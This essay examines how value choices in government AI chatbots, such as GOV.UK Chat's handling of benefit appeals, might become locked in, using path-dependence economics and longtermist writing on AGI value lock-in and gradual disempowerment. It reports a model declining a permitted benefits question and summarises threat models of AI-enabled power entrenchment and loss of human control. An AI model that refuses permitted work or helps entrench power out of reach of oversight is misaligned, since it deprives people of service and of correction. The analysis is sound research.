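# How early deployment choices lock in the values of AI systems in public services

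## What a government adopts with a default model

Governments now use AI models trained by outside companies in public services, where they explain benefits, summarise documents and draft letters. A public body usually adopts the default model, meaning the model as the developer supplies it. Its behaviour is already set, including how cautious it is, when it declines to answer and how much it volunteers. Part of that behaviour rests on value choices, which are decisions about what to favour, permit, refuse or trade off that facts alone do not settle. A legislature could have debated the same choices if an official had proposed them as policy.

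Economists call it lock-in when decision-makers stay with a worse option because switching would cost more than it is worth to them. Choices about values in public AI systems might get stuck in the same way, or they might be easy to change, since software is easier to rewrite than a statute.

### A question about an appeal

After the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) refuses their claim for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disabled person in England might ask a government chatbot whether to appeal.

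Official figures can support either an encouraging or a discouraging answer. Tribunals closed 31,000 social security and child support appeals in April to June 2026, according to the *Tribunal statistics quarterly, April to June 2026*. They heard about two thirds of these and revised the decision in the claimant's favour in 60% of the cases heard. The *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* report that tribunals overturned 3% of initial PIP decisions. Both figures are correct, but the 60% covers only appeals that reached a hearing, while the 3% covers everyone who received a decision, including those who never appealed. Neither gives this claimant's own chances, and whoever chooses the figure for the answer also decides how strongly it encourages an appeal.

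Before a tribunal will hear the case, the claimant must ask DWP to reconsider its decision. The Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review* points out that this step does not protect the original award, so DWP can lower it. That is a risk for someone who was awarded one of PIP's two components and hoped for the other, but not for someone with no award. A warning that the first person needs may scare off the second. The wait is another drawback, at about eight months by early 2026 according to Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds*.

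Propel, a US company that builds software for people on food assistance (the SNAP programme), met the same problem when it wrote tests for chatbots. Its *Building a SNAP LLM eval* sets aside a category of questions where the right answer may depend on whether it comes from a state agency thinking about all its clients or a legal aid lawyer fighting for one of them.

Britain's government chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, avoids taking the lawyer's side by giving no advice. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, built it to sort incoming questions by type, and GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists "requests for advice" as a type with its own response. Our claimant would probably get the steps for appealing and some links. That is more or less neutral for a claimant with a welfare adviser, but a claimant without one may take the lack of encouragement as a hint not to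 appeal.

Often nobody chooses which languages an AI system will use. In *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits*, Guarino recalls with some surprise that when a user in a small Propel trial switched to Haitian Creole, the system continued in Creole, an ability that came with the model. The usual tests cannot show whether the Creole advice was as good as the English. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), the largest public set of questions about British government services, was built from GOV.UK pages and is in English only.

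Finally, somebody has to decide when a person takes over from the chatbot. Some users in the British pilots wanted an adviser who could see their records. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) says the service cannot yet transfer them to one, though the team is working on it. The government promised in *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026) that telephone helplines would stay open, but claimants have to leave the chat and ring.

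### Where the choices sit

A deployed model has several layers, and different layers produce different parts of the appeal answer. The speeds below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Layer | What it affects in the appeal answer | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-text training | Which languages and rules the model handles well | The developer | Months, with a new model |
| Post-training | Manner, length, readiness to advise or decline | The developer; for open-weight models, anyone with the skill | Weeks to months |
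| Developer's behaviour document | The stated aims behind that manner | The developer | Days to edit, months to reach a new model |
| System prompt | Whose side to take, how complete to be | The public body | Hours to edit, days or weeks to test |
| Filters | Whether advice gets through at all | The public body | Weeks |
| Service workflow | Where warnings appear, when staff step in | The public body and the departments that supply staff | Weeks to years |
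| Law that relies on the output | Whether the answer has legal effect | Legislature or ministers | Months to years |

In raw-text training a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Post-training then sets its manner, refusals and priorities. GDS does neither. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that Britain's technology department published in October 2025, names the model as a dated version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, used without further training. Anthropic trains it separately and sees none of the users' questions, according to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*. If GDS dislikes something that training put there, it can steer around it or choose another model. (How far training itself can alter a model's values is a question for later.)

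The choice of model matters because defaults differ. In 2025, the third part of Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval* tested seven models on whether a person who had lost their job and had $10,000 in the bank could get food stamps. The expected answer was no in Texas, which applies an asset limit, and yes in California, which has dropped the limit for most people. On the Texas question, two of OpenAI's models answered correctly and a third, o1, declined to answer. On the California question, OpenAI's models were wrong or declined, while Anthropic's and Google's all passed. Those models are old now and the scores will have changed. But a state that adopted o1 that year would also have adopted its reluctance to answer such questions, probably without knowing it.

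Newer models err in the other direction. Majithia and colleagues tested 11 of them on British questions with only a basic instruction. The models declined at most 1.4% of the time, and their answers contained between 5 and 17 more factual claims, on average, than the reference answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku was the most accurate by average score and also the wordiest. A claimant who needs one deadline and one telephone number has to read through the extra claims, any of which could be wrong.

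Several large developers publish a document that describes how their models should behave, and train the models to follow it. Officials can read this document before they buy, but they cannot edit it. When the developer revises it, the model already in service does not change until the public body moves to a version trained on the new text.

A public body gains real control through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the deployer writes and the model receives with every question. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) shows how much difference one sentence in that prompt can make. In the study, 20 models had to explain refusals under seven sets of rules, three of them from US benefit programmes. In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. A small open-weight model, Gemma-4-12B,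 cited only the assets. That explanation was true but useless, because the family could bring its assets under the limit, reapply and be refused again because of the home.

Arunkumar scored an explanation by whether changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision. When a refusal had several reasons, the smaller open-weight models passed in 23% to 70% of cases, and the leading commercial models in 92% to 99%. The original instruction asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. Adding a request to name every rule behind the refusal raised the pass rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open-weight models that had scored below 90%. A seemingly more helpful instruction, to explain exactly what the person should change, made almost no difference in the three models given it. The cases were synthetic, and the test is lenient, because an explanation passes even if the reader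 would never find the change that works. Still, the default instruction suited record-keeping better than it suited applicants, and a deployer could largely correct this in an afternoon.

Outsiders may find it hard to check what instructions a government has given its chatbot. The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) published the code of its chatbot but kept the prompts private. GDS's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that the prompts would give attackers a significant advantage, and that they contain examples of inflammatory language that could embarrass the organisation. According to the technical documentation, *GOV.UK Chat*, the chatbot still requires a private package for some configuration files. The security argument is serious, given that users made 508 attempts to trick the system during two pilots, although all of them failed. Without the prompts, however, a welfare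 charity cannot read the instruction that determines how the chatbot handles a question about appeals.

Filters check the question before the model answers and the draft before the user sees it. DSIT records that in GOV.UK Chat a language model performs the second check, which looks for advice in the draft, among other things. The filter meant to restrain the default model may therefore rely on that same model's judgement. Filters also take longer to change than prompts. GDS would like answers to appear on screen as the model writes them, because users liked this in testing, but the team expects the necessary redesign of some filters to be substantial work.

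The workflow around the model determines how a warning reaches the reader. On the website, GOV.UK Chat opened with three messages about the technology and its possible errors. GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes how designers condensed these into one for the phone app, which has less room, and added three introductory screens, one of which covers mistakes. GDS repeats the advice to double-check answers in its user guidance, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025). A warning's placement matters as much as its wording. In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) asked the chatbot whether a person with a £33,000 pension must give back a winter heating payment. The chatbot confidently answered no, and suggested only further down that the user check their total income, which determines whether the payment must be returned. LITRG warns in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026)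 that some readers will stop at the first line.

Law is the slowest layer to change. A dependent rule is a law, eligibility test, workflow or record that takes a system's output as its input. GOV.UK Chat has no legal rule of this kind, because by DSIT's account it neither makes decisions nor assists them. But if a regulation treated anyone who had seen the chatbot's notice about deadlines as duly informed, rewording the notice would have legal effect. This possibility is not remote, since GDS's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) describes plans to explore simple transactions inside the chat. Legal texts are slow to catch up even with other legal texts. For example, Arunkumar notes that the federal SNAP regulations still lag behind a 2025 statute.

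### How far governments have gone

Thirty-five of 36 OECD countries use AI somewhere in government, and 27 use it in public services, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). Of the 36, 64% use generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, for at least one purpose, mostly office work. Twenty countries use it to support staff, and 13 use it to help design or deliver services, usually at an early stage such as research or prototypes. The survey leaves out the United States and Germany, and its data stop at the end of 2024, so current use is probably higher.

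Fewer countries check AI systems than use them. Of the 36 countries, 11 audit systems after deployment and eight have a channel for citizens' feedback or complaints. A service without either has few ways to learn that a default is hurting someone.

But much of this activity is young enough to redirect. OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* reports that 58% of nearly 1,500 public-sector cases collected by the European Commission were still in planning, pilot or development. GOV.UK Chat had served just over 7,800 people in the weeks after its quiet release in spring 2026, with benefits among the three most popular subjects, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

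### Supplier, technology, value

The word lock-in often covers three conditions that have different causes and different cures.

GOV.UK Chat depends on two suppliers, since it cannot currently run without Anthropic's model and Amazon's hosting. But GDS has already replaced most of what it started with, including the software framework and interface of the July 2023 prototype. The team tested several models, including open source ones, before choosing Claude for its accuracy at an acceptable speed, and it keeps that choice under review. The service's warnings have also changed. There is little sign so far that its technology or values have become fixed. However, GDS has described a system built for model upgrades without publishing what a change of supplier would cost. Leaving Amazon would probably be harder than replacing Claude, because Amazon hosts the database, the search index of some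 700,000 passages and the model that prepares them for searching.

A government can also become locked into a technology without depending on a single supplier. When the pandemic arrived in 2020, several US states were still paying unemployment benefits through decades-old programs in COBOL, a programming language that no single company controls. Any contractor with the skills could maintain the programs, but replacing them was expensive and risky, so states kept them even as legislators changed benefit amounts and eligibility many times. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, could have the same effect. The OECD observes that governments may favour them partly to avoid relying on one vendor. An agency could still fit its prompts, tests and staff habits so closely to one model that it keeps using that model long after better ones appear.

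A value choice can become entrenched even when no vendor or technology holds it in place. The US poverty line is a formula that no company sells and that anyone could apply by hand, yet it still carries a judgement from the 1960s. Congress could replace the formula next year, so this is far from what philosophers call value lock-in, where one set of values persists for a very long time because the means of changing them are gone.

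In AI services, early choices may be most likely to harden in the test sets used to score models. GDS keeps test sets that pair users' questions with an "ideal answer", and others that pair a question with its correct category. Suppose the ideal answer on appeals, written in the first year, lists the steps and recommends nothing. Later models from any supplier would have to match it to score well, so the service could change suppliers several times and still give answers that recommend nothing. There is no public evidence that this has happened. Rewriting the answer would be easy, but someone would first have to notice that it contains a choice, which is harder because the test sets are not public.

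## Why early choices persist, and when they do not

A value choice that nobody notices persists because nobody tries to change it. Economists and political scientists have mostly studied cases where people know of an alternative, and may even prefer it, but still keep what they have. They developed their theory using the examples of typewriters, steam cars and video recorders, and critics have largely attacked it by disputing the facts about those machines. Much of the theory also applies to public services, where some of the critics' best points are weaker.

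### A lead of five

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur used a small model to show how chance can settle a contest between two technologies, A and B. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes one permanent choice. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. The model assumes increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more attractive as more adopters choose it, for instance because engineers learn from its use and improve it.

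Imagine that the adopters are public agencies and the options are two AI models, a cautious one (A) and a more forthcoming one (B). Every agency that adopts a model makes it a little more useful to the next, which can borrow tested prompts, hire contractors who know the model and ask colleagues elsewhere what went wrong. An agency's payoff from a model is:

base value + r × number of agencies already using it

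Let the base value be 10 for the model an agency prefers and 8 for the other, and let r be 0.5. The first few agencies choose the model they prefer. If A happens to pull ahead, an agency that prefers B compares 10 plus half the number of B's users with 8 plus half the number of A's users. The two sums are equal when A leads by four users. When A leads by five, A is worth half a point more to that agency, despite its preference for B.

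| A's lead over B | What an agency that prefers B gains by taking A | Its choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | B |
| 2 | −1.0 | B |
| 4 | 0 | Tie (assume B) |
| 5 | +0.5 | A |
| 25 | +10.5 | A |

Once A leads by five, both kinds of agency choose it. Each choice adds to the lead, so B never gets another customer. The whole government now runs on the cautious model, although nobody decided that caution should be national policy and half the agencies would have chosen B on their own.

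How soon lock-in happens depends on luck. Until one model leads by five, each adoption is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one, so the square of the lead grows by an average of one per adoption. Lock-in occurs when the square reaches 25, which takes 25 adoptions on average. In one run out of 16, the first five agencies all prefer the same model, and lock-in takes only five adoptions.

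The result depends heavily on r. The tie comes when the lead equals the gap in base value divided by r, which here is 2 divided by 0.5, or 4. If r is 1, a lead of three is enough, and the average wait is nine adoptions. If r is 0.1, one model must lead by 21, which takes 441 adoptions on average, and a country may not have that many agencies choosing a model. Whether increasing returns matter in practice therefore depends on how much one agency gains from another's choice, which nobody has measured for AI models.

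An earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), describes the consequences. An observer who knows every preference and payoff still cannot predict the winner, because accidents of timing decide it. The winner may be the worse technology, and modest subsidies stop working once it is far enough ahead. In the example, when A leads by five, a subsidy of just over half a point wins back B's natural customers. Twenty adoptions later, it would take more than 10.5 points, which exceeds B's base value. A very large subsidy does work, but it may tip the whole market to the subsidized technology. None of this happens under diminishing returns, where popularity makes an option less attractive. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out, so it shares the market with other sources in fairly predictable proportions.

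The example with the two AI models shows lock-in but no harm, because the agencies as a whole would have done equally well with either model. For the worse option to win, returns must grow at different rates. In a numerical example from the 1989 article, A's return is 10 for its first adopter and rises by 1 for every ten earlier adoptions, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. The first adopter chooses A, and everyone else follows. After 100 adoptions, A's return is 20, but B's would have been 34 with the same number of adoptions.

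Arthur leaves a good deal out, and says so. Adopters cannot wait, change their minds or look ahead. Nobody owns the technologies, so nobody can cut a price to win customers. Returns go on rising indefinitely, and if they level off instead, the two technologies can share the market after all. Levelling off seems plausible for AI models, since the hundredth agency's tested prompts add less than the first's. New models also arrive every few months, which keeps reopening the contest. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, see both tendencies in the market for language models: feedback and switching costs that could fix an inferior choice in place, and progress fast enough to stop any leader from settling in. They do not establish which is stronger. (Feedback between models and their users, who may come to want what a model already does, would strengthen the first.)

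### The keyboard and its critics

The theory's most famous example is the typewriter keyboard, whose history David (1985) recounts in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. His machine's typebars struck the paper from underneath, where the typist could not see them, and jammed when they rose in quick succession. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. Remington's mechanics finished the layout in 1873. They moved the R into the top row, which let a salesman quickly type TYPE WRITER using only that row.

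QWERTY had few advantages at first. At the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and inventors were already building machines without typebars that could jam. A rival keyboard called the Ideal had ten letters in its main row that can spell over 70% of English words. David attributes QWERTY's success to touch typing, which people taught on Remington's QWERTY layout from its beginnings in the late 1880s. Employers bought machines that trained typists could use, so new typists learned on those machines too. Retraining a typist was expensive, while changing the keys on a new machine was getting cheaper, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

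Similarly, an agency may be able to replace one AI model with another fairly cheaply, but caseworkers' habits, the wording of forms and the categories in old records are much harder to change. In a later essay, *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, David (1994) says that the information channels and codes organisations need are like long-lived capital equipment. A new model will often have to produce the old categories, whatever judgements went into them, because the rest of the office uses them.

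David also claimed that the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. August Dvorak patented an alternative in 1932, and David cites US Navy experiments in the 1940s in which faster typing on Dvorak's keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) report in *Path Dependence* that Dvorak himself, then a lieutenant commander, supervised the Navy study, that the test was transparently rigged, and that other studies find little or no advantage for his layout. Kay (2013) concludes in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* that QWERTY and its French and German variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

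Other examples of lock-in have also been disputed. David mentioned Britain's undersized railway wagons, but Liebowitz and Margolis cite later research by the historian Van Vleck, which found that small coal wagons suited British conditions. Their favourite counterexample is the video recorder, where VHS overtook Sony's Betamax despite reaching the shops two years later. Recordings were worth more to people whose friends and rental shops used the same format, which should have made Betamax's early lead decisive. But the small Beta cassette held only an hour at first, too little for a film or a football match, and buyers moved to VHS within months of its American launch. When Sony doubled Beta's recording time, VHS recording time also doubled, to four hours. Professional broadcasters, who cared more about editing than playing time, later standardised on Beta.

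### When persistence is a failure

Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones. Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that economists had used the term for three claims of very different strength without distinguishing them.

First-degree path dependence is the harmless persistence of an early choice. A chatbot's designers may happen to list the postal route for appeals before the online route, and later versions keep the order because users know it and changing it would take effort without bringing any benefit.

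In second-degree path dependence, people regret a choice that they could not have known to avoid. For example, an agency might pick the most accurate model available and discover two years later that it gives poor answers in Haitian Creole. Liebowitz and Margolis would consider this bad luck rather than inefficiency if nobody could have known about the problem at the time.

Third-degree path dependence requires an avoidable mistake. People stayed with one option even though somebody knew, or could have found out, that another was better, and there was a feasible way to switch that cost less than the benefit. Liebowitz and Margolis count only this as a failure, because in the other two cases nobody could have done better with the knowledge and means available. They treat the cost of organising the change like any other cost. If coordinating a move would take an impossibly expensive survey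 of every user, then the move was never really available.

They also expect such failures to be rare in markets, because somebody can make money by preventing an avoidable loss. In the numerical example where B is worth 34 after 100 adoptions, the owner of B could pay the early adopters to join and recover the money later. Buyers can also look ahead. People bought CD players in the 1980s while most of their music was on vinyl, because they could see that music was moving to CD. David replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* that the policy implications of path dependence were subtler than the critics presumed.

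The critics make a strong point that persistence by itself proves very little about lock-in. A public service may keep its original model settings for a decade because they work. Anyone who calls this lock-in ought to name a better option, show that it was feasible, and compare its cost with its benefit. A case that fails this test doesn't support the worry that early choices lock in values.

Their reasons for optimism are less persuasive for public services. A discouraging answer about an appeal harms the claimant, who did not choose the chatbot and cannot switch to another provider. No entrepreneur can profit from correcting that harm by opening a better benefits office. Judging efficiency also requires a common scale for payoffs, and when the choice is about values, the payoffs themselves are in dispute. Two people can agree on every fact about a chatbot and still disagree over whether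 it should encourage appeals, because one gives more weight to unclaimed entitlements and the other to disappointed claimants.

If a claimant missed a deadline because a service gave them wrong advice, and nobody could have foreseen the error, officials may have done nothing wrong. By the economists' standard there was no failure, but the state may still owe the claimant money. A value correction, as this subject uses the term, includes remedy for such people.

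### What a correction has to beat

Unlike the adopters in Arthur's model, real agencies reconsider their choices, at the latest when a contract ends. They then face switching costs, which are everything a user must spend or lose to move from one system to another. *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs* (1995), a survey by the economist Paul Klemperer, covers costs such as learning a new product, making it work with existing equipment, and taking a risk on something untried. These costs give a seller power over its existing customers.

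Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro studied how sellers use that power in *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (1988). A seller attracts customers while they are free to choose, typically with low introductory prices, and charges them more later. But in their model, a seller with many captive customers may prefer to keep its price high and let a newcomer have the uncommitted ones. The market then stays open to newcomers even though existing customers are stuck. An established supplier of government AI could likewise keep its old departments for years while losing every new one.

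For a value choice in a public system, the logic comes down to one condition. Correction happens only if:

value of the correction to those who decide > cost of replacing the system + cost of changing the dependent rules + cost of remedy

The left-hand side counts only what the correction is worth to the ministers, managers or legislators who can order it, including any pressure from voters, courts and newspapers. Benefits to claimants count only to the extent that they matter to those decision-makers. Correcting a fault that costs a thousand claimants £500 each may be worth less to a minister than avoiding a week of bad headlines.

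An AI system becomes harder to change with every rule that others build on its output. Suppose an agency uses a model to sort claims into "simple" and "complex". At first the label only decides which team opens the file. Then a staffing formula uses the proportion of complex cases, a regulation sets a shorter deadline for simple ones, and a second agency starts importing the labels. Changing what counts as complex now means changing all of these, and some of them depend on one another, so the work may grow faster than the number of rules.

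When officials change how a system sorts people, those sorted the old way can ask for their cases to be reopened. Officials owe them no remedy as long as they maintain that the old sorting was right. The number of people who could ask grows every day the system runs. This gives officials who suspect a fault a reason not to look too hard, even where replacing the software would take an afternoon.

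The condition also helps clarify Liebowitz and Margolis's distinction. If a correction would cost everyone together more than it is worth, keeping the old choice is sensible, if regrettable. But a correction can be worth its cost to the public and still not be worth it to the people who decide, so it doesn't happen although it should. If a feasible arrangement could have changed that, the failure is avoidable even by the critics' standard. A court ruling or compulsory audit can make the fault matter to people who could previously ignore it, while good records and portable data can make the change cheaper.

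Switching costs can cause harm even when a buyer never tries to leave. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model an AI vendor that chooses how much to spend on preventing harm and a buyer that chooses how closely to monitor the system after adoption. Monitoring benefits the buyer only if it can act on what it finds, by threatening to leave or by obtaining compensation. The model therefore divides the buyer's recourse by one plus the switching cost. When that cost is high, the buyer monitors less, regulators receive less evidence, and the vendor spends less on prevention while still meeting the visible paperwork requirements.

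In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, lowering the switching cost from nine to one, in the model's own units, reduces the probability of harm from 37% to 27%. Adding a strong independent right to audit reduces it to zero. Strong enough audit rights work at any switching cost, because auditing no longer depends on the buyer's willingness to look. Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration, so they show only the direction of the effects. Still, a government worried about lock-in may be able to pay someone else to check the system instead of making switching free.

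### Why politics may hold on longer

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson used the critics' argument to support path dependence in politics. If competition, prices and profit are what correct bad early choices in markets, then politics should be more path dependent than markets, because it mostly lacks them.

A disabled person who dislikes how the DWP explains appeals cannot switch to a competitor, as a shop's customers can. Pierson argues that learning is also slower in politics, because goals conflict and results are hard to interpret. When a policy disappoints, people disagree about whether it failed and why. Politicians who face an election soon have little reason to make sacrifices now for benefits that will arrive under a successor. They may also deliberately make rules hard to undo, by requiring special majorities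 or long procedures, because they expect their opponents to win eventually. A group that wins once can use the authority of the state to strengthen its position for the next contest, which is a form of increasing returns.

Liebowitz and Margolis concede much of this. They write that poor arrangements "might have considerable permanence" where governments can coerce people and nobody can make an enforceable bargain with those in charge. They are also less confident that the law corrects itself, since new law builds on old law and cannot easily break from it.

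There is also evidence in the other direction. Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein studied how US states adopted statutes for limited liability companies, a business form that spread from state to state. Uniform rules help firms that trade across state lines, so the earliest version of each provision had an advantage, much like the first model to build up a lead. The states did converge strongly, but the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard. Legislators seem to have looked at what others had written and improved on it. However, this is an area of commercial law, where well-organised businesses notice bad drafting and complain, while benefit claimants have fewer lobbyists to do this for them.

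Governments, unlike markets, can also make everyone switch at once. The 1983 version of Arthur's paper opens with an island where drivers may choose either side of the road. Once enough of them keep to one side, no small inducement will get an individual to change. Sweden drove on the left, and in a 1955 referendum about 83% of voters opposed changing. Parliament ordered the change anyway, and on one Sunday in September 1967 the whole country moved to the right. The switch was expensive and took years of preparation, but the law solved a coordination problem that individual drivers could not. A legislature that wanted to could do the same with a benefits formula or a standard for chatbots.

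Pierson argues that change continues within limits until something erodes whatever keeps the arrangement in place. For public AI systems, this suggests looking closely at who benefits from the current setting. An unpopular default that no group relies on may disappear at the next software update, but one that saves a department money by leaving work to another is likely to have defenders.

### Knowing too late

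A government could avoid much of this by getting its value choices right at the start, but David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why that is hard. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industry and daily life depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his cases, lead in petrol, carmakers designed engines for leaded fuel and refiners organised production to supply it, so removing the lead later meant changing both the engines and the refineries.

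An early choice is easy to correct at first, but becomes harder to correct with every rule that depends on it. At first there also seems to be little reason to correct it, because nobody has yet seen the fault. Correction becomes possible if evidence of the fault appears before the change takes more effort than it seems to be worth. Collingridge's dilemma can therefore end in either correction or lock-in.

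Some faults in AI systems show up quickly. Propel and Arunkumar found theirs just by giving the models test cases. An agency can run such tests in a week and repeat them for every new model, which was not possible with petrol.

Other faults are very hard to detect. Suppose a chatbot's neutral tone leads a few more people in every hundred to give up on an appeal. They do not complain, because they do not know that a different answer might have changed their minds. They are also missing from tribunal statistics, which count only people who appealed. To detect the effect, the agency would have to compare similar groups who received different answers and wait months for the outcomes. Most governments in the OECD's survey are not set up to do this, since they do not audit AI systems after deployment. Agencies may well come to depend on a system before they discover the effects of value choices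 like this one.

Collingridge concluded that decision-makers who cannot foresee a technology's effects should favour options they can correct cheaply, and should keep watching for signs of error. Following this advice, for example by keeping a second supplier ready or delaying a dependent rule, costs money every year, and the spending has no visible benefit if the original choice turns out well.

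### From costly to permanent

All the cases so far involve changes that are expensive or slow. Leaded petrol took decades to remove, but by 2021 service stations everywhere had stopped selling it for cars. Some other writers believe advanced AI could lead to value lock-in, which would be much worse because no way to change course would remain.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that values that now seem natural often owe their place to past events that might have gone otherwise, and that some have lasted extremely long. China's Han dynasty adopted Confucianism after centuries of rivalry between schools of thought, and Confucianism then shaped Chinese government for about two thousand years. MacAskill compares the present to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon set. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can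 do the full range of mental work people do, could fix values in place.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines how an institution run by AGI could preserve its values. Past regimes lost hold of theirs because founders died, successors reinterpreted them, officials disobeyed, or rivals invaded. An AGI-run institution could escape each of these problems. It could store a very detailed digital record of its values, with error correction to prevent information loss, and consult an old copy of itself to check that its current decisions still matched the original intent. Its staff would not age or desert, and backups in many places would survive disasters. If it also had no rival strong enough to threaten it, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years and perhaps far longer. This is an argument about what is technically feasible and is not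 a forecast that anyone will do it. It also requires AI systems that keep faithfully pursuing the goals they start with, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill adds a global concentration of power to the events that could have such lasting effects, and thinks several of these events are fairly likely within our lifetimes. In a summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he says he is "not very confident" that they will occur, but thinks they are likely enough to be worth preparing for.

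A benefits chatbot can be hard to change without being an early stage of permanent lock-in. A correction that costs more than it is worth today can still happen later if its value rises or its cost falls. Scandals, court rulings and elections raise its value to those who decide. The cost falls when an agency replaces an ageing system for some other reason, because it is already paying for most of the work and can correct an old value choice for little extra. AI that writes and tests code should make such replacements cheaper. For a correction never to happen, its cost would have to outweigh its value at every moment from now on, under every future government, and high switching costs alone are far from enough to ensure that.

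An early choice can last a long time and still be reversible. Arthur's model may suggest otherwise, because its losing technology never recovers, but that result depends on assuming that nobody chooses twice and that the returns to adoption never run out. The QWERTY keyboard has lasted about 150 years, and although anyone can now change the layout of a computer keyboard in its settings, most people have not bothered.

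*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" to describe how a short period of entrenchment can turn into a longer one. For example, a group might gain secure control of a world government for ten years and use that time to develop the means to stay for another fifty. As long as each period is long enough to secure the next, the group never has to answer to the public. The mechanism is coherent, but it requires someone who holds power, wants to keep it and controls the relevant technology. An official who leaves a chatbot's default setting alone meets none of these conditions. The developer of a model that many governments use might come closer, though a rival developer, a new model or a change in the law could each break the sequence.

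Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve people partly because they need them. Citizens pay taxes, staff the offices and fill the army, and most obey the law without being forced. They can also resist from within, as when a soldier refuses an order or a caseworker bends a rule. This dependence has given even harsh governments reasons to educate people and avoid provoking them too far. If AI does more of the work, governments could draw their revenue from the profits of AI and rely on machines for policing and administration. Elections might continue, but citizens would have less leverage to back up their votes.

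This argument concerns the left-hand side of the condition. Even if an AI model became very easy to correct, those in charge would not correct it unless the public's complaints mattered to them somehow. Kulveit and colleagues believe the process could become "effectively irreversible", because the economy, the culture and the state would all stop needing human participation and could each weaken people's influence over the others.

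Their main historical comparison is with rentier states, which live off oil or similar income and depend less on taxing their people. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, uses the comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a good deal of their oil money on citizens' jobs, health care and schooling. Their citizens do have little say in how they are governed. The comparison therefore supports a fear of losing control more than a fear of losing income, and control is what matters for a value choice. Norway supports neither fear. It was already a settled democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. If that generalises, countries that begin the transition with strong institutions may keep them.

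Existing welfare states raise another difficulty. Governments already support many pensioners and people with severe disabilities, often generously, even though these people receive more from the state than they pay in. Voting, family ties and ordinary moral conviction evidently explain part of this support. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these groups are protected by a political system which the state's need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers helped to create, and that nobody has seen how that system behaves once the need is gone. That is true, and it makes their claim hard to support or refute.

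Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People in them slide towards disaster without organising, striking or voting for anyone who promises to stop it. In the history of technology, resistance and conflict have repeatedly changed the course of events, and Jedlička expects the same with AI, possibly before the most capable systems arrive. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but it does not guarantee a good result, since resistance can entrench bad rules as well as remove them, and Jedlička counts path dependence and lock-in among the social forces at work.

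*Position* also treats the decline as preventable, and recommends passing the tax while governments still have reason to listen to the people it would protect. Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic, and write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Part of the disagreement can be tested by observation. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments should become slower to correct faults in public services as their revenue shifts from wages to the profits of AI, even where corrections are getting cheaper. No government's revenue has yet shifted far enough to show whether this happens.

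## The US poverty line

The US poverty line began as one researcher's tool for comparing groups of families. It now helps decide who gets food aid, health coverage and free school meals. No vendor or technology prevents it from being changed, so any lock-in must have another cause.

### Three times a food budget

According to Fisher (1992), in *The Development and History of the Poverty Thresholds*, Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the Social Security Administration (SSA), set out to learn which families with children were most at risk of a low income, not to define poverty for the whole country. In January 1964, President Johnson announced a War on Poverty, and his economic advisers used a poverty line of $3,000 a year for every family, regardless of size. This understated poverty among children compared with poverty among older people, so Orshansky extended her method to the whole population.

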